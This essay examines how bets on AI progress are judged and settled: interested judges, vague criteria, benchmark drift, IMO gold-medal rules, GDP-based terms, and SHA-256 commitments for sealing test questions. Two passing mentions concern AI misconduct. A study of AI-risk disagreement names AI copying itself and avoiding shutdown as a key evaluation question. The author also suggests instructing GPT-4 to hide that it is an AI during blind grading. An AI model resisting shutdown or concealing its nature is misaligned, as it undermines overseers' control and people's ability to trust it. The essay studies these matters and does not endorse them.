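The totals differ by only seven points, but the marks on individual questions differ by 31 points in all. Some of this difference comes from the model, because Caplan and Barnett marked separate sets of answers. GPT-4 answered the credit question "false" in Caplan's set and, correctly, "true" in Barnett's. The gap on the minimum wage question looks more like a difference between markers. Both answers confused a rise in demand with a rise in the quantity demanded. Caplan took off three points for this error and called the answer "almost perfect", while Barnett took off twelve for this and other faults.

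Taking the lower mark on each question gives 54, a B, and taking the higher gives 85. A strong model would get an A from either man, but the result for a model near the boundary could depend on the marker's mood and on which of its possible answers it happened to give.

Caplan could fairly easily have graded blind by having somebody type up a few students' papers and mix the model's in with them. The model would also have needed instructions not to reveal that it was an AI, since one of GPT-4's answers in 2023 began with a statement that it could not draw diagrams.

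Neither side seems to have publicly conceded or settled since 2023, so the bet is probably still open, with two years to run. In early 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to a listing on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Caplan has little reason to hurry, because he holds Barnett's money and, as he noted in 2023, inflation was eroding the value of what he might have to repay. The terms already account for expected inflation, though, so he gains only if inflation is higher than expected. Barnett might well win if the test were held today, but he and Caplan never agreed on who can call for it before the deadline, or whether Barnett gets a second try if his first choice of model fails.

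### Litt and the *Annals of Mathematics*

Unlike Caplan, the mathematician Daniel Litt has no marking scheme for the bet he agreed to judge. His opponent is Tamay Besiroglu, Barnett's partner in the 2022 offer. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. Besiroglu wins if the best models of March 2030 can write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. The AI has to work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and can spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper.

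The budget was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper. One trader on Manifold worked out that, at $100,000 a paper, a company could match the journal's yearly output of about 40 papers for $4 million. Another asked how failed attempts count toward the budget. If each attempt costs $100,000 and only one in a hundred produces a good paper, a good paper costs $10 million on average. Someone suggested in reply that the limit should apply to the average cost of a success, but advised checking this with Besiroglu.

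A trader also asked whether one paper would be enough, since the market's title referred to "an Annals-quality math paper" and the terms to "papers". Besiroglu posted ChatGPT's interpretation of his own bet, which did not satisfy the trader. Litt then wrote that the capability had to be repeatable, although an AI's unaided proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, would be enough. He worried about a model that could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others, and said that in an unclear case he would "err on the side of giving the win to Tamay". Litt had a stake in the bet he was judging and could hardly have offered more, but the promise still relied on his good faith.

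Litt soon had doubts about the test. He had meant it as a proxy for whether models would be better than people at mathematical research, but in an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, he called it "a very poor proxy". He explained that some mathematicians write an *Annals* paper every year and he had written only one, yet he could prove interesting theorems that they probably couldn't, because he approached mathematics differently. A model might therefore write *Annals* papers cheaply and still leave plenty of work for humans. At that point he put his chance of losing the bet at about 25%, perhaps a little higher.

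By February 2026 Litt had changed his mind. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as writing, "I now expect to lose this bet", and admitting that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. The same statement describes the standard as the level of "the best few papers published in 2025", which could be higher than that of an ordinary *Annals* paper, and it doesn't mention number theory. Litt probably wasn't trying to raise the standard, since he expected to lose. But the bettors had worked out their terms in a thread on X, and by then several paraphrases were circulating. A less generous judge could have decided the bet on the differences between them.

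In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years. Litt called it the first autonomous AI result "that I find exciting in itself", as Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reported. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, said he would have accepted the work for the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. If the bet had required only one *Annals*-quality result in any field, with Gowers as judge, Besiroglu would have had a strong claim that month. But Litt's bet required repeated success in number theory, so this result did not settle it.

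Litt conceded in early August, shortly after OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems. Even then he told Be Giant that the event he had bet against "still has not happened", although he expected it very soon. He had imagined that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, but this turned out to be wrong. The high-quality work that models were doing was "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. Litt conceded more than three years early based on a forecast, so his concession is good evidence of what a well-informed sceptic expected in August 2026, but not proof that AI was already writing number theory papers for the *Annals*.

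A stricter judge could have withheld a decision for some time over the word "papers" alone. The same problem arose in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster scored ten predictions made that January. One prediction gave AI only about a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions, but several people objected that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the papers. The forecaster called the result ambiguous and said AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit".

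In November the exception in Litt's bet almost mattered. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement than the original hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library verified it. Litt had told Epoch AI that he expected AI to solve none of the Millennium Prize problems autonomously within ten years. He had already conceded the bet, so he never had to judge how much of the proof was Alpöge's work.

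### When to believe an interested judge

Caplan's two As and Litt's concession are easy to believe because each went against the judge's financial interest. Suppose, for example, that a judge with a stake in the bet admits defeat 70% of the time when he has lost and 1% of the time when he has won, and otherwise claims victory. If he was equally likely to win or lose, then when he admits defeat, the chance that he lost is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.01), or 99%. When he claims victory, the chance that he won is only 0.99/(0.99 + 0.30), or 77%.

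So far nobody has had to accept a ruling in Caplan's or Litt's favour. If Caplan gives two borderline papers a B+ in 2029 and keeps the $500, Barnett will have reason to call on Tabarrok, even if the marks are honest.

The money is also a small part of what such judges have at stake. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row when he accepted Barnett's offer, and he advertises the record. But he published every answer and every mark, so his readers could catch him if he cheated. Litt's colleagues could also read any paper he rejected. The risk of being caught probably does more than the size of the stake to keep an interested judge honest, but only when outsiders can inspect the work.

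### Ten tasks and a panel to be agreed

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that other people will judge, between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. It lists ten tasks, adapted from earlier challenges by Marcus. If AI can perform eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

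| Task | What the judges would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | How many films, and how many slips |
| Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | The same, and who writes the questions |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious invention | How close is close enough |
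| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Which games, and what the basics are |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Whom the briefs must persuade |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | How to establish that no bug remains |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | What "Pulitzer-caliber" means |
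| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | What "Oscar-caliber" means |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | What "Nobel-caliber" means |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Which proofs count as fair tests |

Marcus and Brundage left "Pulitzer-caliber", "Oscar-caliber" and "Nobel-caliber" undefined. If the judges reject all three of those tasks, AI can score at most seven out of ten, and Brundage loses. A Pulitzer jury compares a year's books with each other, but this panel would have to guess how such a jury might have treated a book that nobody entered. Scientists usually need years to find out whether a discovery has shifted a paradigm. One reader thought these tasks went well beyond general intelligence and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal.

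Forecasters agreed at the time. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, which required AI to do eight of the ten tasks by the bet's deadline. In related questions on the same page, which had a later deadline of 2030, the forecasts were 99% for answering questions about a novel and 90% for the proof task.

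Brundage's stake implies that he thinks his chance is above 20,000/22,000, or 91%. A footnote to the bet weakens that inference. Both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the winner directs $22,000 to charity and neither man saves any money by winning. Suppose Brundage would have given away $20,000 anyway, and values a dollar to Marcus's charity at *v* times a dollar to his own. He then breaks even at

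*p* = (20 − 22*v*) / (22 − 22*v*).

If Brundage considers Marcus's charity worthless, the figure is still 91%. It falls to 82% if he thinks Marcus's charity is half as good as his own, and to 55% if he thinks it is 80% as good. Marcus and Brundage also sensibly asked readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

The proof task is the only one that became something like a test. The original version required an AI to translate "arbitrary" proofs into formal language, and no finite number of successes could establish that it can. Litt raised concerns about this version with Ernest Davis, who had framed the challenge. A published proof typically cites other theorems, and if nobody has formalized those, the AI has to translate them too, along with whatever they cite. The amended task allows only papers whose cited results are already in formal libraries or lie within *N* further pages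 of reading. An AI passes if it translates 20 such papers from different areas and gets all 20 right.

Requiring twenty successes out of twenty is a severe standard, since a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). An even chance of passing requires a success rate of about 97%. The amendment also left *N*, which sets the difficulty, "TBA", so the bettors or the judges still have to choose it.

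The judges are to decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for which the terms suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. AI can therefore pass a task that nobody has had it attempt, if it could have done the task within those limits. This sensibly prevents a capability from failing merely because nobody wanted the product. But running all ten tests could take $10 million of computing and about two years of one person's work, far more than the $22,000 at stake. Neither bettor has to pay for this, so the judges would probably have to estimate some of the results. They must also decide whether a single broadly general system, with some tailoring, could do all ten tasks.

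Evidence from 2026 bears on several tasks. The 17.4 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann proof are strong evidence that AI can handle formal mathematics on a large scale, but the task is a different job, the faithful translation of 20 human papers. The same proof might count towards the discovery task if the judges treat mathematics as science and Alpöge's part in it as "little or no human involvement". They would probably want more than one discovery, though, because the task calls for "discoveries".

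Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that a newer Anthropic model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Both are old games with plenty of written guides, whereas the bet requires an AI to learn almost any new video game quickly. Agents playing a *Slay the Spire* game through software built for it won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. A lenient judge could say that they had mastered the basics. In the same piece, the forecaster mentions "how poor AI agents' writing still is". The remark is an aside about research papers, but it is slight evidence against Brundage on the Pulitzer task.

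Marcus and Brundage left the choice of judges to "mutual agreement" and didn't specify how to appoint them if the two can't agree. By contrast, the rules of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet on the Turing test specify how to choose the judges. Marcus and Brundage could surely have agreed on judges more easily in December 2024 than they will in January 2028, when each will be able to guess how a prospective judge would vote.

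### Judging by the letter or by the spirit

Caplan won a $100 bet with the commentator Mark Steyn over whether the United Kingdom would officially withdraw from the European Union by 1 January 2020. Britain had voted to leave and did so at the end of that month, so Caplan's win might look like a technicality to anyone who had followed the argument behind the bet. In *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, Caplan praised Steyn for accepting the loss without claiming a moral victory. A judge told to follow the spirit of the bet might have hesitated to rule for Caplan. But the terms specified a date and an official status, so the bet needed no judge and Steyn could check the result himself.

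The argument for discretion is stronger for bets on AI, because the bettors often can't foresee what success will look like. Caplan also has a 20-year bet on economic growth with Holden Karnofsky, who expects something unprecedented. If autonomous AIs built factories in space, official statistics might omit their output. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promises to "strive to count" such production when he judges the result, even though counting it would help Karnofsky. They couldn't have listed every form the production might take in advance. Litt used his discretion in much the same way, and Besiroglu got his money years before any journal could have settled the matter.

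Each of these bets was, or will be, decided by someone who must be willing to rule that they lost. Other bets depend less on the judge's goodwill. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* has a $1,000 bet on the answer and also trades in the market, but three judges agreed on in advance will decide it. They will read the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026 and assess, for each, whether an AI agent did the research from a single high-level goal. This question is at least as vague as some of those facing Marcus and Brundage's panel, but the judges have a fixed set of papers to assess.

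Another question on Manifold, about whether a machine can match human experts in an exam, requires a "disinterested third party" to mark the answers blind. If nobody runs the exam, the person who posted the question will settle it by estimating whether an AI could have passed. This gives that person a good deal of discretion, but they have promised not to trade on the question, so they have no financial stake in the result.

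None of this helps if people lose track of what they agreed. In Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, an opponent describes noticing that a bet from 2011 had come due and that Caplan had not written to collect. Caplan thought the bet had another year to go, so the loser had to tell him that he had won. Caplan has since put his full list of bets on a public wiki, as he announced on Econlib, and updates it when he makes a new bet or an old one resolves.

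## Bets decided by a benchmark, a competition or an official statistic

Bettors who would rather not depend on each other's good faith can settle a bet with an outside result, such as a benchmark score, a competition medal or a figure from a government statistics office. Neither bettor produces the result, anyone can look it up, and somebody usually publishes it whether or not there is a bet. The bettors also don't have to interpret terms like "Nobel-caliber".

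Bettors can still misjudge how hard the test is, though, and they can choose a number on which they never really disagreed.

### Seven milestones

In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered a bet that relied mostly on figures from outside sources. They would lose the earlier version of the bet if two of their seven milestones occurred before 2026. After changing his mind about the pace of AI, Barnett reviewed the list and decided that nearly every milestone had been a poor choice.

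| Milestone | What Barnett concluded later |
|---|---|
| Above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | Training runs were doubling in size every six months, fast enough to get there easily |
| Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
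| Above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt each | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold was probably easier than he had assumed |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away | He still thought he was right about this one |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

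Barnett could have found most of these faults before making the offer. If 80% of the MATH problems are routine, a model can reach 90% by solving all of those and half of the rest. On MMLU, a model that knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80%. DeepMind had described the problem with APPS in its paper on AlphaCode, a programming system, but Barnett missed it. He also seems not to have extrapolated the trend in training runs, a doubling every six months, which amounts to 128-fold growth in three and a half years.

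He was perhaps too hard on himself about MMLU. A reader pointed out that ordinary people score about 35% on it, experts about 90%, and GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, about 45%. So a person needs real knowledge to reach 80%. But how hard an exam is for people is a poor guide to how soon a model will pass it, and the trend in model scores was a better one.

The rule that two milestones were enough also made the offer more generous than it looked. If each milestone had an independent 23% chance of occurring before 2026, the chance of at least two was

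1 − 0.77⁷ − 7(0.23)(0.77⁶) ≈ 50%.

The milestones weren't fully independent, because the same progress in language models would help with several of them. If they had been so closely linked that either all seven would be met or none would, the bet would have been even with each at a 50% chance. They were actually somewhere between that and independence, so Barnett and Besiroglu needed to put the chance of most milestones well below 50%.

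Only two people took the bet, which surprised Barnett once he saw how poor his side of it was. One reader wondered whether people who talked about fast progress really believed in it. Barnett thought instead that few people had realised how weak the benchmarks were, because finding out took some digging that he hadn't done either. A third person replied to the offer and thought he had a bet, until Barnett told him they had never finalised it. An open offer should therefore specify what counts as accepting it.

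Barnett conceded shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he didn't think he had lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% across MMLU's 57 subjects, but the terms required more than 80% on every subject, and he doubted it had done that. He expected to lose eventually and thought that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu didn't concede until 23 December. One of the winners accepted the early payment but asked to be able to reverse it if the bet turned out differently. That option is worth having in any early settlement, because it lets a bettor pay based on a forecast and still collect if they turn out to have won.

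By 2025, according to one reader who looked back at the list, all the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met, but the two "real world" ones, dishwashing and driving, had not. This fits the common view that robots have progressed more slowly than language models, but part of the difference may come from what companies choose to publish. AI developers advertise their benchmark scores. The dishwashing milestone counted only reports that gave a malfunction rate and a time for at least ten dishes. The driving milestone required a document from Tesla that included the mistakes a human driver had stepped in to prevent. Tesla, not the bettors, controlled whether that figure was published, and it has little reason to publish it unless it is flattering.

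### Benchmarks that change during the bet

Even a published score may not mean the same thing at the end of a bet as at the beginning. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025, and several of the measures they were forecasting changed during the year. The maintainers of OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, changed most of its tasks in July, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, which can change. Scores from January and December are therefore hard to compare.

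Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, differed between testers. The survey's starting score of roughly 25% came from OpenAI's own test of its o3 model, whereas Epoch's best score for o3 was 18.7%. In a bet on whether o3 would reach 20%, the choice of tester would have decided the winner. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April and the question went unanswered. The terms of a bet on a benchmark should at least specify the version, the tester and what happens if either disappears.

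Fast progress can also saturate a benchmark, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened at the end of 2024. By September 2026 it was 94%, as the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Two people who chose FrontierMath in late 2024 for a bet ending in 2030 would have had their result in under two years and no useful test for the rest of the period.

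### One gold medal, several sets of rules

A competition avoids some of these difficulties because its problems are new each year, so no model can have trained on them, and people outside the AI companies write them and set the medal thresholds. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would become powerful, settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for a bet. The IMO is an annual contest for school students with six problems over two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would earn a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

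Christiano at first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at some problems and the medal thresholds. He later pointed out that AI had not improved during that week, so the change had nothing to do with forecasting AI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money. Both thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%. Christiano proposed scoring the result in bits of credit, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit if there was a gold medal, and Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if there wasn't. Somebody who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, or Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight without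 one. A reader objected that doubling was far too strong for a question that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably update much less.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, enough for a gold medal. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score in a statement that a user quoted in *gdm claims gold medal* (2025), a discussion on the Zulip forum for the proof-checking language Lean. Christiano accepted that an AI had achieved a gold-medal score.

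The same two performances would have failed under rules set by others. People who work on computer-checked proofs had earlier proposed the IMO Grand Challenge. The AIMO Prize offers $5 million for a gold-level model. Traders on Manifold also had a narrower question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*.

| Rules | Main conditions | Did the July 2025 results count? |
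|---|---|---|
| Christiano's | Formal or ordinary written proofs, the same time limit as the students, a system fixed beforehand | Yes |
| IMO Grand Challenge | Problems and proofs in Lean, open-source release before the contest | No |
| AIMO Prize | An approved competition, with code, data and parameters made public | No |
| Manifold's narrower question | A model that the public could already use | No |

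Yudkowsky had the Grand Challenge in mind when he made his forecast. He then noticed that one of its conditions was open-source release, called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and restated his forecast to be about whether the technical capability would exist. Without that correction, Christiano could have claimed the win in 2025, because both models were proprietary.

Some people on Lean Zulip wanted to relax the Grand Challenge's rules after the fact. One argued that the rules existed to make the result verifiable, and that the IMO had now verified Google's proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that the purpose had always been to promote open-source methods and computer-checked proofs. Another participant wrote that nobody can waive agreed criteria afterwards. That seems right to me for bets, even when the conditions look fussy, because the other side accepted the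 odds with those conditions in place.

The real-money contract *ai wins math olympiad in 2025* was more dangerously flawed because its first sentence provided for payment if "any AI" won gold by the end of the year, but its official sources were the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. About $1 million changed hands among 929 traders. "Yes" sold for a tenth of a cent in the last listed trades, even though two companies had announced gold-level scores months earlier. Anyone who had bought "Yes" because of the title stood to lose nearly all their money. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a similar mismatch between its title and its verifiers, which were the Grand Challenge's committee and the AIMO Prize's sponsor, XTX Markets.

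If the bet had required official entry, Google's result would have counted and OpenAI's would not. According to a comment on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI was not among the firms that cooperated with the IMO on testing. Yudkowsky would still have won, but only because of Google's result. Bettors could also disagree about how much help a model may receive. In a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Google said it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about the IMO. Christiano's rules allowed this, but a bettor who wanted to test unaided reasoning might have excluded it.

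Christiano had anticipated many of these problems. Before the 2025 contest, he posted long settlement rules on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Under these rules, a company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's grading of its own proofs if it looked defensible, so the score used to settle the market could depend partly on the judgment of a company with an interest in the result.

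His rules also dealt with a confusion about dates. Yudkowsky had said "by end of 2025", whereas Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until December. The July results made the difference irrelevant, but if an AI had succeeded in October instead, both men could reasonably have claimed to have won.

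The medal was a rough measure of ability. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems, and four annual contests gave AI four chances at an easy set. One reader, who had been on the jury of a related competition, argued that a specialised program might have scored 35 points in 2015 without coming close to solving that year's hardest problem. In 2025, neither company's model solved the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* concluded that this left little room for the new models to show progress, because models already on sale could sometimes solve the medium-difficulty problems.

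### Economic growth as the test

Government statistics have published methods, and AI companies don't calculate them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* uses one of the best known, real GDP per person. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho are betting against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. They negotiated the terms on X over two days in August 2026, and the agreed document covers several ways a simple bet on growth could go wrong.

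The first is a rebound from a recession. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 88 and returns to 102 a year later. It has grown by 16% in a year, but the country is only 2% richer than before the recession. The terms therefore compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, and MacAskill's side wins only if output per person exceeds that peak by 15%. Moll posted this clause the day after his original proposal. MacAskill added a clause that only humans count as population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

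Statisticians also revise their figures. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes several estimates for each quarter, and the bet settles as soon as any release shows enough growth. But if the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions can't reopen a settled bet. These rules are sensible but slightly favor the fast-growth side, which wins if a revision lifts an old quarter from 14% to 16% before the bet ends, and keeps the money if a first estimate of 16% later drops to 14%.

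The bettors adjust the payments for consumer price inflation since August 2026. At 3% annual inflation, Moll's $40,000 would become about $50,000 by early 2034. Nobody holds the stakes, although Ho could owe $200,000. The bettors will choose a neutral arbiter only if a dispute arises.

This bet tests the economic effect of AI, not its capability. Growth of 15% in a year would be strong evidence that AI can do a great deal of valuable work, because it is hard to see what else would cause it. A lack of such growth would be much weaker evidence that AI can't do that work, since regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of power stations could hold the economy back while the models improve. Todd's review covers a period like this. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems but had not had large effects on GDP or employment. Todd and most other forecasters had expected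 the economy to stay roughly normal, so Moll's side could win this bet without being right about AI.

### Do the numbers separate the two sides?

A benchmark score can settle a bet without resolving the disagreement behind it. Ana might expect a model to get 95% on a multiple-choice reading test and still deny that it understands fiction. If Ben thinks the model does understand fiction but also expects 95%, they can't settle their disagreement by betting on the score, even if the scoring is objective.

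The median forecasts for 2025 in Epoch AI's survey were fairly accurate, except on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
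| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI split the respondents by whether they expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who did tended to make higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The early group's average accuracy score was −0.014 and the later group's was 0.059, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so a year of benchmark results gave little reason to trust one group's long-term view over the other's. The survey is less informative about committed sceptics, because 90% of the respondents expected such machines by 2040.

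Epoch explains that people can have long timelines for different reasons. Some expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. Others expect them to rise quickly but don't think the scores measure progress towards AI that can do everything. Epoch describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that such AI is decades away. A bet between them on FrontierMath would have left much of their disagreement untested.

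Barnett's change of mind after his bet shows the same gap. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His date for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, and it stayed that late partly because he expected regulation or war to cause delays. Barnett reasonably declined when a reader told him that, having lost, he should now accept the claim he had bet against, that AI could become extremely dangerous within three to seven years.

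Benchmarks are better suited to disagreements about the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On four AI questions, including the Olympiad gold, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, gave them 9.7%. Todd found a similar order over the following years, with superforecasters and the public underestimating progress most, experts underestimating it less, and company leaders being slightly too optimistic. He was more bullish than most, yet he predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. He also expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. The mathematics of 2026 suggests that the gap was small and that FrontierMath was a better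 guide to real research than he thought.

Revenue may be a better test for people who accept the scores but doubt that AI is useful. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the miss, but Epoch calculates that a current one would probably have raised the forecast to no more than $19 billion. Paying customers are decent evidence that AI is useful, although revenue also depends on prices and how much investors will spend to win customers.

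The deepest disagreements about AI may have no metric that would settle them. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the concerned group's median forecast was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Over eight weeks, the participants searched for the questions that would change their minds the most and could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Questions about economic effects and many ordinary capabilities mattered less. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that such small effects are partly inevitable, because people who knew of a single question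 that would settle their disagreement would already disagree less.

Bettors can at least check beforehand how much a result would matter to them. Christiano did so in 2022, writing that an Olympiad gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Since he gave the gold an 8% chance, to be consistent he had to lower the 25% only to about 23.7% if it didn't happen (0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% ≈ 25%). He also listed questions about which the result would provide little evidence, including whether AI progress is continuous, which was close to the main point of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He wrote that the two had looked for a disagreement on those questions that they could bet on, but had not found one.

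## Sealing the questions with a hash

Bettors who can't find a suitable benchmark can commission their own questions, as Ana and Ben did when they agreed on forty questions about newly written stories. Somebody then has to keep the questions until the test, perhaps for two years. Posting them online risks contamination. But if Ana keeps them on her laptop, Ben can't tell whether the questions she produces in December 2028 are the ones she started with. She could have tried each question on every new model and replaced the ones the models answered well.

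Contamination can raise a score substantially. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. It also cites research showing that contamination inflates scores more in larger models, so the risk to a bet on future models is greater if those models are larger.

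Keeping the questions private keeps them out of training data but makes the result harder to trust. Truong and colleagues point out that some companies both run private benchmarks and sell services to the developers they rank, and outsiders can't check whether this affects the questions. Ana has a more direct conflict of interest, since she has bet $700 on the result.

### Commit now, reveal later

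A hash commitment lets Ana keep the questions secret and prove later that she hasn't changed them. It relies on a hash function, a public recipe that turns a file of any length into a short string. The usual choice is SHA-256, whose output is always 256 bits, or 64 characters using the digits 0–9 and letters a–f. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash.

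For Ana and Ben, the procedure would go like this:

1. The author finishes a plain text file with the forty questions and the marking rules. Plain text is safest, because a word processor can alter a file when someone merely opens and saves it, and a single altered character gives a different hash.
2. Ana adds a salt, a line of at least 32 random characters from the same set of sixteen, which her computer generates. She keeps it secret.
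3. She computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole file, salt included.
4. She publishes the hash in the signed terms and gets a trusted timestamp for it.
5. On the agreed date, the model and the graduates answer the questions.
6. Ana releases the file and the salt. Ben computes the hash himself and compares it with the published one.

If the hashes match, Ben knows that Ana fixed the questions before the date in step 4. This inference depends on two properties of the commitment, hiding and binding. Hiding means that people who see only the hash can't learn anything useful about the file, which keeps the questions out of training data. Binding means that Ana can't produce a different file that matches the hash, so she can't swap the questions after publishing it.

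The commitment can't be absolutely binding, because there are infinitely many possible files and only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so some files must share a hash. Two files with the same hash are called a collision, and the commitment is binding in practice because collisions are too hard to find. The obvious method is to hash random files until two hashes match, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for SHA-256. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take around ten trillion years.

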